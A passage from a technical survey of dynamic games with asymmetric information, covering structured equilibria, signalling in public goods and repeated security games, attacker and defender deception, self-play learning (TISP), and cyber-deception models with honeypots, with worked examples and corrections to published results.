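Vasal and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a two-stage game adapted from Fudenberg and Tirole's textbook. At each stage, two players decide whether to contribute to a public good. Both receive 1 if at least one of them contributes. Contributing costs a player 0.2 or 1.2, and only that player knows which. Each player's cost is 1.2 with probability 0.1 and stays the same in both stages.

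The backward pass starts with the second stage. A high-cost player never contributes, because 1.2 is more than the good is worth. A low-cost player gets 0.8 from contributing. Not contributing yields 1 times the probability that the other player contributes, so it is better if that probability is above 0.8. If π₁ and π₂ are the public beliefs that players 1 and 2 have high costs, one solution is as follows:

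| Public belief | Low-cost player 1 contributes | Low-cost player 2 contributes |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ and π₂ both below 0.2 | With probability 0.8/(1 − π₁) | With probability 0.8/(1 − π₂) |
| π₁ below 0.2, π₂ above | Always | Never |
| π₁ above 0.2, π₂ below | Never | Always |
| Both above 0.2 | Always | Always |

A player who is thought likely to have low costs is thus left to pay for the good if the other player may well have high costs. This gives players a reason to act in the first stage as if their costs were high.

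In one equilibrium, player 1 never contributes in the first stage, and player 2 contributes only if their cost is low. Player 2's action therefore reveals their type. If player 2 contributes, π₂ falls to 0 and player 1 contributes in the second stage with probability 0.9 × 0.8/0.9 = 0.8. If player 2 does not contribute, π₂ rises to 1 and player 1 contributes whenever their own cost is low, which has probability 0.9. Player 2's expected payoffs from the two stages are these:

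| Player 2's cost | Contribute in stage 1 | Do not contribute in stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| High | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

A low-cost player 2 could raise its second-stage payoff from 0.8 to 0.9 by pretending to have high costs. This signalling effect of 0.1 is smaller than the 0.8 it would lose in the first stage. Player 1 gets 0.9 in the first stage by relying on player 2 and only 0.8 by contributing, so neither player gains by deviating.

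The 0.9 for a low-cost player 2 who holds back also shows why the update uses the equilibrium map. Player 1 expects only high-cost types to hold back, so player 1 wrongly becomes certain that player 2's cost is high. If the update used the deviating plan, in which neither type contributes, π₂ would stay at 0.1 and player 2 would get 0.8 in the second stage.

This equilibrium has a mirror image with the players' roles reversed. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each low-cost player contributes in the first stage with probability 0.8/(0.9 × 1.2), or about 0.74. By Bayes' rule, a player who does not contribute in the first stage has high costs with probability 0.3. The paper's formula for this belief gives 0.13, apparently by mistake, since low-cost players would not be indifferent at that belief. If only one player contributes at first, the other can rely on that player to contribute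 again in the second stage.

With an infinite horizon, a single equation must determine the maps and the future payoffs together. Vasal and colleagues solved it numerically on a grid of beliefs for discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. When future payoffs mattered more, low-cost players declined to contribute at more beliefs, to appear high-cost. High-cost players sometimes contributed. This lost them 0.2 immediately but helped them coordinate with the other player and benefit from later contributions.

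In simulations with a discount factor of 0.95, the players almost always learned each other's types within a few rounds. Low-cost players earned between 0.865 and 0.894 per round, depending on the initial beliefs. Two low-cost players would each earn 0.9 per round by taking turns perfectly, and at most 0.81 by randomizing independently.

### Linear in time, exponential in types

Each stage takes the same amount of work, so the total grows linearly with the horizon. A game with two players and two actions each has about 275 billion public histories before the twentieth stage. But if each player has two types, the public belief is only two numbers. A grid with 100 values for each number has 10,000 points, so twenty stages require solving 200,000 one-stage problems.

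However, the grid grows quickly with the number of types and players. With three types per player, the belief about each player has two dimensions and about 5,000 grid points, so two players have about 25 million combinations. Three players with two types each have a million combinations.

Solving the problem at each grid point can also take work, because it may require checking cases one by one, as in a signalling game. With two actions, each type can play either one or randomize, so two players with two types each give 3⁴ = 81 cases. In general, the exponent is the total number of types across players. At least one type randomizes in 65 of the 81 cases, and each of these requires solving equations in one to four unknowns.

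A finer grid does not guarantee an accurate answer. In the public goods game, suppose everyone knows that player 2's cost is low. A low-cost player 1 expects a second-stage payoff of 0.8 if π₁ is just below 0.2, but 1 if π₁ is just above 0.2, because player 2 then always contributes. Rounding the belief to the nearest grid point can therefore change the future payoff by 0.2. The value functions of some zero-sum games have no such jumps.

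### Equilibria the method cannot find

Vasal and colleagues prove that structured strategies can reproduce any combination of expected payoffs that other strategies can achieve. But the structured version of an equilibrium need not be an equilibrium, because players in the original may have used the history to decide whom to reward or punish.

In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect after any defection. Structured strategies cannot carry out this threat, because there are no private types and so the public belief never changes. The only structured equilibrium is to defect at every stage. Vasal and colleagues say that in general they cannot tell whether structured equilibria have better or worse outcomes than other equilibria.

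There may also be no structured equilibrium. The usual existence proofs require that best replies not jump in certain ways, but the belief update and future payoffs can both jump. Vasal and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the one-stage problem to have a solution. The first stage of their public goods game has solutions even though it violates this condition.

Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, give a two-stage zero-sum game with no structured equilibrium, although Vasal (2020), in *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, had argued that a solution always exists. The game amounts to one with a coin that starts on heads or tails with equal probability and that only Alice sees. She either turns it over or leaves it, and Bob pays her a small bonus c, less than 1/3, for leaving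 it. Bob sees whether she turned it but not which side is up, and then names a side. He pays her 2 if he correctly names heads, 1 if he correctly names tails, and nothing beyond any bonus if he is wrong.

Bob is indifferent when the coin shows heads with probability 1/3. In the only equilibrium, Alice makes it show heads with probability 1/3 whichever side it started on. Bob's belief is then 1/3 whether or not she turned it. A structured strategy would require him to name heads with the same probability b in both cases. But Alice has to be indifferent as well:

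- If the coin starts on tails, turning it gives her 2b and leaving it gives her c + 1 − b, so 3b = 1 + c.
- If it starts on heads, leaving it gives her c + 2b and turning it gives her 1 − b, so 3b = 1 − c.

No single b satisfies both equations. In the equilibrium, Bob names heads with probability 1/3 + c if she turned the coin and 1/3 − c if she left it. His belief is the same either way, but he has to remember what she did. The linear program for zero-sum games finds this equilibrium easily because it does not require structured strategies.

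The example also shows the gap in Vasal's proof, which assumes that the set of structured strategies is *closed*, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it. Let c be 0.1, and suppose Alice's strategy gives Bob slightly different beliefs in the two cases. Bob may then name heads with probability 0.43 in one case and 0.23 in the other. As the two beliefs converge, these strategies approach one in which Bob has the same belief in both cases but acts differently. That strategy is not structured, so the set is not closed.

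Tang and colleagues also show that, in a close variant of the model, players can forget their past types without losing any payoffs that a sequential equilibrium could achieve. The loss comes from the other reduction, which replaces the public actions with a belief that depends on the players' strategies. In 2024, they called it an open problem to find any strategy-dependent summary that guarantees an equilibrium.

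### Games without signalling

In earlier work, Nayyar and colleagues (2013) avoided the existence problem by making the strong assumption that, given the public information, the belief about the players' private information does not depend on their strategies. This holds, for example, if everyone learns all the types one stage later, or if chance draws new types at every stage, independently of the past.

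The update F then no longer contains γ. At each belief, the players face a one-stage game with private types and fixed future payoffs, and every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium. The number of possible beliefs can also be much smaller. For example, if two players with two types and two actions each learn all types after one stage, the next belief depends only on the previous stage's types and actions, so there are at most 16 beliefs per stage instead of a grid of 10,000.

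This assumption rules out signalling, and the public goods game violates it. When player 2 does not contribute, the probability that their cost is high is 1 under the equilibrium strategy, but it would be 0.1 if neither type contributed.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, dropped the assumption at about the same time as Vasal and colleagues. In their *common-information-based PBE*, too, each player's strategy depends on a public belief and that player's private state. Their model adds a public state, such as the condition of a shared network, and noisy public observations of the private states. Their algorithm also works backward, solving a joint condition on strategies and beliefs at each stage.

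Ouyang and colleagues also explain when to expect signalling. If a player's private information affects only that player's future payoffs, as costs do in the public goods game, other players still want to know it because it helps them predict what the player will do. If the information affects only other players' payoffs, the player may or may not have a reason to reveal it. Signalling disappears when the information will not affect anyone's future payoffs.

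They proved existence for a subclass of games and, according to Tang and colleagues, conjectured it more generally. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) disproved the conjecture with a counterexample before the coin game did. The same paper identifies a class of games that do have such equilibria, because nobody needs to signal. In the simplest case, actions do not affect how types change, and a player's reward does not depend on their own type. Players have no reason to act differently when their type changes, so their actions reveal nothing about it.

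### Dependent states and hidden actions

All of this becomes harder if the types are not independent. Suppose two companies test different parts of the same oil field. Each company's result is evidence about the other's, so a company's beliefs about its rival depend on its own result. The public belief must then assign probabilities to combinations of types. For two players with two types each, it consists of three numbers instead of two, and a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about 177,000 points instead of about 10,000. If the types also change over time, a player's past types may still contain useful evidence about the others, so the player can no longer safely forget them.

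*A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) reduces each player's private information to a summary that is sufficient for making decisions. The public belief then covers these summaries and the state of the system. In a *sufficient-information-based PBE*, players' strategies depend on the public belief and their own summaries. An algorithm can again search for such an equilibrium one stage at a time, and the paper gives conditions under which one exists. How much computation this saves depends on the summaries, because the public belief has to cover every combination of them.

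Hidden actions cause a different problem. Suppose two farmers draw water from the same underground source, and neither sees how much the other takes. A farmer who takes more than their strategy prescribes knows that the water level is lower than the other farmer thinks. If both see the same reading from a public gauge, they will interpret it differently.

*An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023) therefore gives each player a separate belief based on the common information, and every player can compute all of these beliefs. The method still works backward, provided each step has a solution, but it generally guarantees only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The result is also a PBE if the players have no common observations.

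### A defender who commits

*Stochastic Stackelberg games* (Vasal, 2020) adapts the backward–forward algorithm to security games in which the defender commits to a strategy first. For each public belief, the algorithm considers every map the defender could commit to and finds the attacker's best reply, which is again a one-stage fixed point. The defender then chooses the map with the best result. Because the attacker sees the commitment, the belief update changes with each map the defender considers, whereas without commitment the update always uses the map that the others expect.

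The computation again grows linearly with the horizon, although each belief now requires solving an optimization that contains a fixed-point problem. The defender's plan must also be optimal from every history onward, so it cannot include threats that the defender would later prefer not to carry out. An ordinary Stackelberg commitment for the whole game could include such threats.

Vasal's example is a repeated game in which the attacker has one of two permanent types and the defender has no private information. Each stage counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. The stage payoffs are these:

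| | Type 0, A1 | Type 0, A2 | Type 1, A1 | Type 1, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| D2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The paper does not specify whose payoff is listed first, but it is presumably the attacker's. If it were the defender's, a defender certain of facing type 0 would do best to randomize, but Vasal reports that both players use pure strategies.

If the game lasted only one stage, type 0 would always play A2. Type 1 would play A1 against D1 and A2 against D2. The defender would do best to commit to D2 if the probability of type 1 is below 2/3, and to D1 if it is above.

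Repetition can change type 1's behaviour. Both types do better when the defender plays D1, so both want the defender to believe that the attacker is type 1. Against D2, type 1 can signal this by playing A1, which yields 0 instead of 1. Type 0 would not imitate the signal, because it would lose 2 immediately and later gain at most 1 per stage, worth 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1.5 in total. In one solution, type 1 therefore accepts 0 in the first stage and gets 3 in every later stage, instead of 1 throughout.

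If type 1 is unlikely enough, there is also a solution in which both types always play A2 against D2. The algorithm's rule leaves the belief unchanged after an unexpected move, so type 1 cannot identify itself by playing A1.

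## Repeated defence of targets against an attacker of unknown type

In Vasal's security game, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker sees it. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) mainly studies the case where both sides move simultaneously. In each of T rounds, a defender spreads K resources over N targets and an attacker with a fixed private type attacks one target. Both sides then see which targets were protected and which one was attacked. The defender can learn about the attacker's type from its attacks, so the attacker may choose a worse target now to mislead the defender.

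### Payoffs, beliefs and a reason to deceive

An attacker of type λ gets R(i, λ) from attacking target i if it is unprotected and a lower payoff, P(i, λ), if it is protected. If the defender protects target i with probability xᵢ, the attacker expects

EU(i, λ) = xᵢ · P(i, λ) + (1 − xᵢ) · R(i, λ)

The defender also has two payoffs for each target i, and an attack on i gives the defender G(i) more if i is protected. These payoffs don't depend on the attacker's type, but the type affects which targets the attacker is likely to choose. After each attack, the defender updates the probability of each type using Bayes' rule.

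Suppose a defender can protect one of two targets, North and South, in each of two rounds. Northern attackers get 3 from attacking an unprotected North and 1 from attacking an unprotected South. For southern attackers, these payoffs are swapped. Either type gets −1 from attacking a protected target. The defender gets 1 if the attacked target is protected and −1 if it is not. The two types are equally likely.

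If each type attacked its favourite target in the first round, the defender would know the type in the second. Against a known northern attacker, the defender protects North with probability 2/3 in equilibrium, and the attacker gets 1/3. If the defender mistook a northern attacker for a southern one, the defender would protect North with probability only 1/3, and the attacker would get 5/3. Deceiving the defender in the first round therefore raises the attacker's second-round payoff by 4/3.

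Deception lowers a northern attacker's first-round payoff by 4 − 6x, where x is the probability that the defender protects North in that round. Northern attackers gain from deception if x is above 4/9, and southern attackers gain if x is below 5/9. At least one of these conditions always holds, so no equilibrium fully reveals the attacker's type.

In one equilibrium, both types attack each target with probability 1/2 in the first round, so the defender learns nothing about the attacker's type. The defender protects each target with probability 1/2 in the first round, and protects the target just attacked with probability 5/8 in the second. In the second round, each type attacks its favourite target. A northern attacker gets 1 + 0.5 by starting with North and 0 + 1.5 by starting with South, for a total of 1.5 either way, so it is willing to randomize.

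The defender's belief is 1/2 after either attack, but the defender responds differently to each. This game has no equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the round and the belief, so the stage-by-stage method for structured equilibria would fail here.

### Remembering only the attacks

Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which past attacks are the only history either player uses. The defender has no private information, so its past allocations reveal nothing, and they don't affect later payoffs. If either player ignores them, the other has no reason to remember them.

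This reduces the number of histories. With five targets, two resources and three rounds, the defender has 10 possible allocations and the attacker has 5 possible attacks, so each round has 50 possible outcomes. The players make decisions at 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 full histories, but at only 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 attack histories.

The defender also no longer needs a probability for each allocation because, as in one-shot security games, the payoffs depend only on each target's probability of protection, or *coverage*. At each history, five coverage probabilities that add up to at most 2 can replace the ten allocation probabilities. With two attacker types, the strategies of both sides shrink from 51,020 numbers to 465. The number of attack histories still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and with five targets, ten rounds would produce about 2.4 million.

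### From two best replies to one program

To find an equilibrium, Nguyen and colleagues first write each side's best reply as a linear program. At attack history h, a type chooses its attack probabilities yᵢ as follows:

maximize Σ yᵢ · [EU(i, λ) + v(h, i)] subject to Σ yᵢ = 1, y ≥ 0

Here v(h, i) is the most that this type can expect from the remaining rounds after attacking target i, and is zero in the last round. The dual program has a single unknown, the value v(h) of the best attack:

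minimize v(h) subject to v(h) ≥ EU(i, λ) + v(h, i) for every target i

A test called *complementary slackness* connects the two programs. Feasible solutions to both are optimal exactly when each unknown, multiplied by the gap between the two sides of its matching constraint, gives zero. For the attacker, this means

yᵢ · [v(h) − EU(i, λ) − v(h, i)] = 0

The attacker therefore chooses only targets that tie for best, counting both the immediate payoff and the future.

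The defender's problem is simpler, because coverage affects neither the belief nor future play. Let p̄(λ, h) be the prior probability of type λ times the probabilities that it would make each attack in h. This is the belief before rescaling, which would not change the best coverage. The value of protecting target i is then

wᵢ = G(i) · Σ p̄(λ, h) · yᵢ(λ)

where the sum runs over types and yᵢ(λ) is the probability that type λ attacks i at h. The defender's linear program and its dual are:

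maximize Σ xᵢwᵢ subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ K, 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1

minimize K·u₀ + Σ uᵢ subject to u₀ + uᵢ ≥ wᵢ, u ≥ 0

We can think of u₀ as the price of a resource and uᵢ as the value of a fully protected target above that price. For example, if three targets have values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and the defender has one resource, the defender protects the first target. One dual solution is u₀ = 0.3 and u₁ = 0.2, with the other unknowns at zero. The slackness conditions are:

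xᵢ · (u₀ + uᵢ − wᵢ) = 0, uᵢ · (1 − xᵢ) = 0, u₀ · (K − Σ xᵢ) = 0

Nguyen and colleagues define the strategies as an equilibrium if the conditions for both sides hold at every attack history. The final program keeps all the constraints of the linear programs and minimizes a number δ that must be at least as large as the left side of every slackness condition. None of these left sides can be negative, so δ is zero exactly when the strategies are an equilibrium. The published version reverses the signs in the defender's last two conditions, presumably by mistake, and as printed would accept a defender who protects nothing.

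The program is not convex, because it multiplies unknowns. The attack probabilities multiply both the coverage and the attacker's values, the coverage multiplies the defender's prices, and p̄ multiplies attack probabilities from all earlier rounds. The average of two solutions therefore may not be a solution. A solver can also stop at a positive δ that no small change would reduce, without having found an equilibrium. Li and colleagues' linear program for repeated games avoids this, but only when the game is zero-sum.

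A small δ still limits how much either side can gain by deviating. Each attacker type can gain at most NTδ, and the defender can gain at most (2N + 1)δ times the number of attack histories. In the example with five targets and three rounds, these limits are 15δ and 341δ. However, the defender's limit is an average over the whole game, so after a sequence of attacks with probability 0.001, the possible gain from that point on could be 1,000 times larger.

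### Play after unexpected moves

Nguyen and colleagues define PBNE by testing strategies only at histories that occur. This is weaker even than weak PBE, which requires optimal play everywhere under some belief. *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the same test for an approximate Nash equilibrium and requires good play at every history for an approximate PBE. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) calls an equilibrium "weak" if it meets the equilibrium conditions only at histories with positive probability.

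The first theorem in Nguyen and colleagues is meant to close this gap. By this theorem, for every such PBNE there is a sequential equilibrium with the same play at all histories that occur. The proof uses small trembles to find a belief at each unreached history, then replaces the strategies from there onward with an equilibrium of the remaining game. But the proof does not show that the players still want to follow the original path after these replacements.

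They may not. Suppose the defender has one resource to protect three targets over two rounds. Every attacker type gets 3 from hitting target 1 if it is unprotected and 2 if it is protected. Hitting target 2 or 3 gives the attacker 1 if that target is unprotected and 0 if it is protected. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an unprotected target 1, 10 if it hits an unprotected target 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise.

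The attacker could threaten to attack target 2 or 3 at random in the second round if the defender protects target 1 in the first. The defender would then lose at least 5 on average. The defender therefore protects target 2 in the first round, loses 1 when the attacker hits target 1, and protects target 1 in the second round. These strategies satisfy the definition because the attacker never has to carry out the threat, even though doing so would be irrational because target 1 always gives the attacker a higher payoff. If the attacker instead responds by attacking target 1, as in the proof, the defender wants to protect that target from the start. No sequential equilibrium has the original path of play, so the theorem is false as stated.

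Strategies that depend only on past attacks cannot include this threat, because it responds to a past allocation. One can prove that some sequential equilibrium uses only such strategies by requiring every attack and allocation to have at least a small positive probability, finding an attack-only equilibrium under this restriction, and letting that minimum probability shrink to zero. This argument also repairs the proof that attack-only equilibria exist, which assumes that payoffs vary continuously even though beliefs can jump when an attack's probability reaches zero.

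The δ program may still return a different equilibrium. After an attack that no type makes in equilibrium, p̄ is zero for every type, so every wᵢ is zero and any coverage passes the defender's test. The attacker's conditions still apply there, but they take the defender's coverage as given, even if it is senseless.

### How often attackers deceive

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a type 1 attacker attacks a target that is not best for it in the current round. They drew rewards at random between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1, and averaged each data point over 220 games.

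In two-round games with two attacker types, deception was most common when the prior probability of type 1 was intermediate. When the defender is almost certain of the type, one misleading attack changes little. Deception also increased as the number of targets rose from 4 to 12, probably because more targets give the attacker more ways to mislead and more to gain. It decreased as the number of resources approached the number of targets, since a defender who can protect almost everything has less need to know the type. With three types, deception depended mainly on the prior probability of the attacker's own type and less on how the remaining probability was divided between the other two.

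Adding a third round made deception in the first round somewhat more common. This deception also peaked at a higher prior probability of the attacker's type than it did with two rounds, in a range where misleading the defender may take two attacks. Attackers who deceived in the first round often did so again in the second. Those who had not were most likely to start deceiving in the second round when the prior probability of their type was low.

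Another experiment compared three situations in three-round games with five targets. The attacker either maximized its total payoff or cared only about the current round, and the defender either allowed for deception or assumed that the attacker was short-sighted. When the defender did not expect deception, a deceptive attacker gained a lot and the defender lost heavily. Both the gain and the loss were much smaller when the defender allowed for deception.

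The North–South game has the same pattern. These are the expected payoffs for an attacker and the defender over both rounds:

| Situation | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted attacker, defender expects this | 1.33 | 0 |
| Deceptive attacker, defender expects a short-sighted one | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| Equilibrium | 1.5 | 0 |

Here the attacker still benefits from deception in equilibrium, but the defender loses nothing because the game is not zero-sum.

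Deceiving a simpler kind of learner can yield even larger gains. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies games without private types, in which the opponent always chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the other player's past actions. It compares the most a player can earn from this opponent with the most they could earn by announcing a fixed randomized strategy. In one game, the best announced strategy earns nothing, but alternating between two actions earns 1 about every other round because the opponent keeps preparing for the wrong one. If payoffs can be arbitrarily large, so can the gain from deception. Even in zero-sum games, approximating the best deceptive payoff within any constant factor is NP-hard, although a linear program can find the equilibrium.

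The δ program was slow. Two-round games with up to ten targets took a modest amount of time, but three-round games took more than 24 minutes with only five.

### A defender who commits in each round

Nguyen and colleagues also consider a game in which the defender commits to a coverage at the start of each round and the attacker sees it before choosing a target. The defender then has infinitely many options, and in 2019 they did not know whether a PBNE always exists. Limiting the defender to a finite list of coverages makes it possible to compute an approximate equilibrium.

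One claimed result covers games with two targets, two attacker types and one resource, where rewards are positive, penalties are negative, and the defender may not randomize between commitments. According to this result, these games have a PBNE in which the attacker always chooses the best target for the current round. If correct, it would justify, at least in this very small case, earlier research on repeated security games that assumed short-sighted attackers.

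However, the North–South game meets these conditions and seems to be a counterexample. If attackers were always short-sighted, the defender would first commit to protecting North with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so that the two types attack different targets and reveal themselves. In the second round, the best commitment against a known northern attacker again protects North with probability 2/3, so the payoffs from deception are the same as before. A northern attacker is willing to be short-sighted only if the first-round probability is at most 4/9, and a southern attacker only if it is at least 5/9, so no first-round commitment makes both willing. The result probably needs a further condition.

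### Learning backward from the last round

Chen and colleagues developed *temporal-induced self-play* (TISP) to handle more rounds. In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself. Such programs usually start each game from the beginning, so they get little practice in situations that their current strategies rarely reach. TISP instead trains on the last round first, then the one before, and so on. In each round it proceeds as follows:

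1. Choose a set of sample beliefs about the informed player's type.
2. For each belief, start many one-round games, drawing the type from that belief. If the game has a changing state, such as positions on a map, draw that at random too.
3. Train strategies for both players, using the values already learned for the next round to estimate future payoffs.

For a belief between the samples, TISP averages the trained strategies, with weights inversely proportional to the squared distance from the belief to each sample. With samples at 0.4 and 0.6, a belief of 0.45 gives the first strategy a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. During play, the program updates the belief using the strategies learned in training, and resets it to equal probabilities after an action that no type should take.

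Chen and colleagues tested two versions. TISP-PG gradually adjusts the strategies in the direction that raises expected payoffs, and TISP-CFR uses regret matching. They compared both with the program from Nguyen and colleagues on repeated security games. The table gives the most that a player could gain by deviating, averaged over 21 priors:

| Targets | Rounds | Earlier program | TISP-PG | TISP-CFR |
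|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 10⁻⁸ | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 6 | about 10⁻⁵ | 0.211 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 10 | Out of memory | 0.473 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 6 | about 10⁻³ | 0.408 | 0.285 |
| 5 | 10 | Out of memory | 0.842 | 0.847 |

The earlier program is far more accurate when it fits in memory. TISP can handle ten rounds because it trains at the same number of beliefs in every round, however many histories lead to them.

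Another version of TISP-PG learns without being given the rules by which the game changes. In zero-sum games with ten rounds, two targets and two types, its average error over five games was 0.88. A recurrent neural network, which reads the whole history and trains from the first round forward, had an error of 15.2. Training backward with one network for all beliefs, instead of separate strategies at sample beliefs, gave an error of 27.5. TISP-PG's error was almost the same in general-sum games, at 0.89, but rose to 1.89 in zero-sum games with three types. More types also require more sample beliefs to cover the possibilities.

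For zero-sum games, Chen and colleagues state a bound on the error:

ε = T · (d · U + c/√n)

Here n is the number of training iterations, d is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest sample, U is T times the range of payoffs in one round, and c is a constant. The first term grows with the square of the number of rounds. With ten rounds and a payoff range of 20, a d of 0.01 alone would allow an error of 20, so the bound is much looser than the measured errors.

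The proof also has a gap. It bounds the error of complete strategies averaged over all training iterations, but during play TISP uses the average strategy for the current round, computes a new belief from it, and looks up a strategy for the next round. The resulting strategy can differ from the averaged complete strategy.

This matters in a zero-sum version of the North–South game, where the defender's payoffs are the negatives of the attacker's. The equilibrium is the same as before, with a belief of 1/2 after either attack, so looking up a strategy for that exact belief must give the same coverage both times. If the defender protects North and South with probability 1/2 each throughout, an attacker can get 2 instead of 1.5 by attacking its favourite target twice. Averaging between sample beliefs may help, because two beliefs slightly above and below 1/2 could then produce the required coverages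 of 5/8 and 3/8, but the proof does not show that training will find them.

Another problem with TISP-PG is that when it evaluates a change to the informed player's strategy, it also changes the opponent's belief to match. This makes sense for a player who announces a strategy in advance, but in a PBE the rule for updating beliefs stays fixed when a player considers deviating, as it does in the backward–forward algorithm of Vasal and colleagues.

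This difference matters in another of Chen and colleagues' test games, called Exposing. Player 1 first chooses one of two actions and gets 1 for choosing the first. Player 2 may then guess player 1's type, getting 10 if correct and −20 if wrong. Player 1 gets 5 if player 2 guesses, whether or not the guess is correct. Chen and colleagues describe the best PBE as one where type 1 always chooses the first action and type 2 does so with probability 1/3. Player 2 guesses after either action, so type 1 gets 6 and type 2 gets 5.33.

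But type 2 could get 6 by always choosing the first action, so this is not an equilibrium. TISP-PG learned something close to it. TISP-CFR, and TISP-PG without the assumption about beliefs, instead learned a PBE in which both types choose the first action, player 2 doesn't guess, and player 1 gets only 1. The assumption thus helped TISP-PG find an outcome that is better for player 1 but would require a commitment. The errors in the security games are more reassuring, because Chen and colleagues measured them by checking for profitable deviations.

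### A defender who hides the real target

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) returns to exact computation by assuming that the game is zero-sum. It also reverses the roles by giving the private information to the defender, who knows which of several sites is the real asset. The attacker moves through a network and tries to reach that asset. At each step the defender allocates resources to one site, and the attacker sees the choice. Allocating resources to a decoy can mislead the attacker but leaves less for the real asset. In the counterpart game in *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), the attacker hides its goal and the defender allocates resources.

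The linear program replaces beliefs and strategies with the joint probability of each type, history and action. This removes the products of unknowns, as realization weights do in the sequence form. The dual program gives the attacker's strategy.

In an example on a 4 × 4 grid, site 0 is the real asset with probability 0.2 and site 1 with probability 0.8. At the first step, the defender allocates resources to site 0 with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it is a decoy. If the attacker sees an allocation to site 0, its belief that site 0 is real rises from 0.2 to 0.53. In one possible continuation, the defender keeps allocating to site 0 whichever site is real, so the belief stays at 0.53 until the attacker reaches a fork. At that belief, both directions have the same expected payoff for the attacker. Before the game starts, the defender's expected payoff is −16.68, compared with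 −20.6 if the attacker knew the real asset.

Pan and colleagues also test for PBNE only at histories with positive probability. At all other histories, their program has the defender choose every site with equal probability, which may not be a sensible response. Like other linear programs on game trees, theirs still grows exponentially with the horizon.

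## Intruders hidden in a computer network

In the repeated security games above, the defender knows that there is an attacker and sees every attack. A network operator often has neither advantage, because an intruder can behave like an ordinary user. Two models deal with this problem. In one, the defender sees what a user does but doesn't know whether that user is an intruder. In the other, the defender sees only noisy alerts, while the intruder sees everything. The first model allows any payoffs, but a solver is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium quickly. The second has an algorithm that provably converges, but the game must be zero-sum and only one side may lack information.

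### Users who may be attackers

*Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) studies a game between a defender and a user who is either legitimate or an attacker. The defender may also have a private type, such as well or poorly equipped to analyse intrusions. Defenders can add to an attacker's uncertainty with *honeypots*, decoy systems that contain nothing of value and that legitimate users have no reason to visit.

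Their example has three stages. First, the user contacts either an employee, the chief executive, or a fictitious person whose profile the defender created, while the defender protects the employee's computer, the chief executive's computer, or neither. Next, the user may request more privileges, which the defender permits or restricts. Finally, the user may access the sensors of an industrial plant, which the defender can monitor at a cost. At each stage, the players move simultaneously and then see each other's actions, which determine the next *state*, such as which computer the user has reached. Huang and Zhu set up this example but do not solve it.

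After each stage, each player uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the other's type from the action it has just seen. Huang and Zhu add random noise to the payoffs so that players cannot simply deduce each other's types from them. A noisy payoff would still be evidence about the other player's type, but players do not use it in the update.

To keep the computation small, they let strategies depend only on the player's type and the current state. From a given starting point, there are 36 possible histories before the last stage but only four states. However, the defender's beliefs in the same state can differ depending on the history. If the defender protects the employee's computer, messages to the employee and to the fictitious person both lead to the honeypot. Only an attacker would write to the fictitious person, but the defender has to respond in the same way to a user who wrote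 to the employee. Strategies that also depend on the public belief, like those of Vasal and colleagues, do not have this restriction.

### Turning best replies into a bilinear program

Huang and Zhu start by guessing the beliefs at every stage. They solve the game backward from the last stage using these beliefs, recompute the beliefs from the resulting strategies, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. Solving each stage requires finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game with private types.

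Let b(θ) be the current belief that a player has type θ, and σ(a | θ) the probability that this type takes action a. Let U₁ and U₂ be the players' payoffs from the current stage plus the value of the stages that follow. For each type, the program introduces an unknown v that must be at least as large as the payoff from every action that type could take:

v₁(θ₁) ≥ Σ b(θ₂) · σ₂(a₂ | θ₂) · U₁(a₁, a₂, θ₁, θ₂), for every action a₁

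The sum runs over the other player's types and actions, and player 2 has a matching constraint. The program then minimizes

Σ b(θ₁) · v₁(θ₁) + Σ b(θ₂) · v₂(θ₂) − E[U₁ + U₂]

This is the total the players could gain by switching to their best replies, with each type weighted by its probability. It cannot be negative, and it is zero when every type with positive probability plays a best reply. Huang and Zhu write the same program as a maximization, but the published version has a plus sign where the strategies should multiply the payoffs.

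The program is *bilinear*, meaning that the expected payoff contains products of the two players' unknown probabilities but would be linear if either player's strategy were fixed. Nguyen and colleagues' δ program also contains products of unknowns, but it covers all the rounds at once.

The privilege request is a small example. Huang and Zhu give its payoffs only as symbols, and the following numbers fit their pattern. The defender's payoff comes first, and both players get 0 if the user makes no request.

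| | Attacker requests | Legitimate user requests |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Restrict | 3, −3 | −1, −1 |

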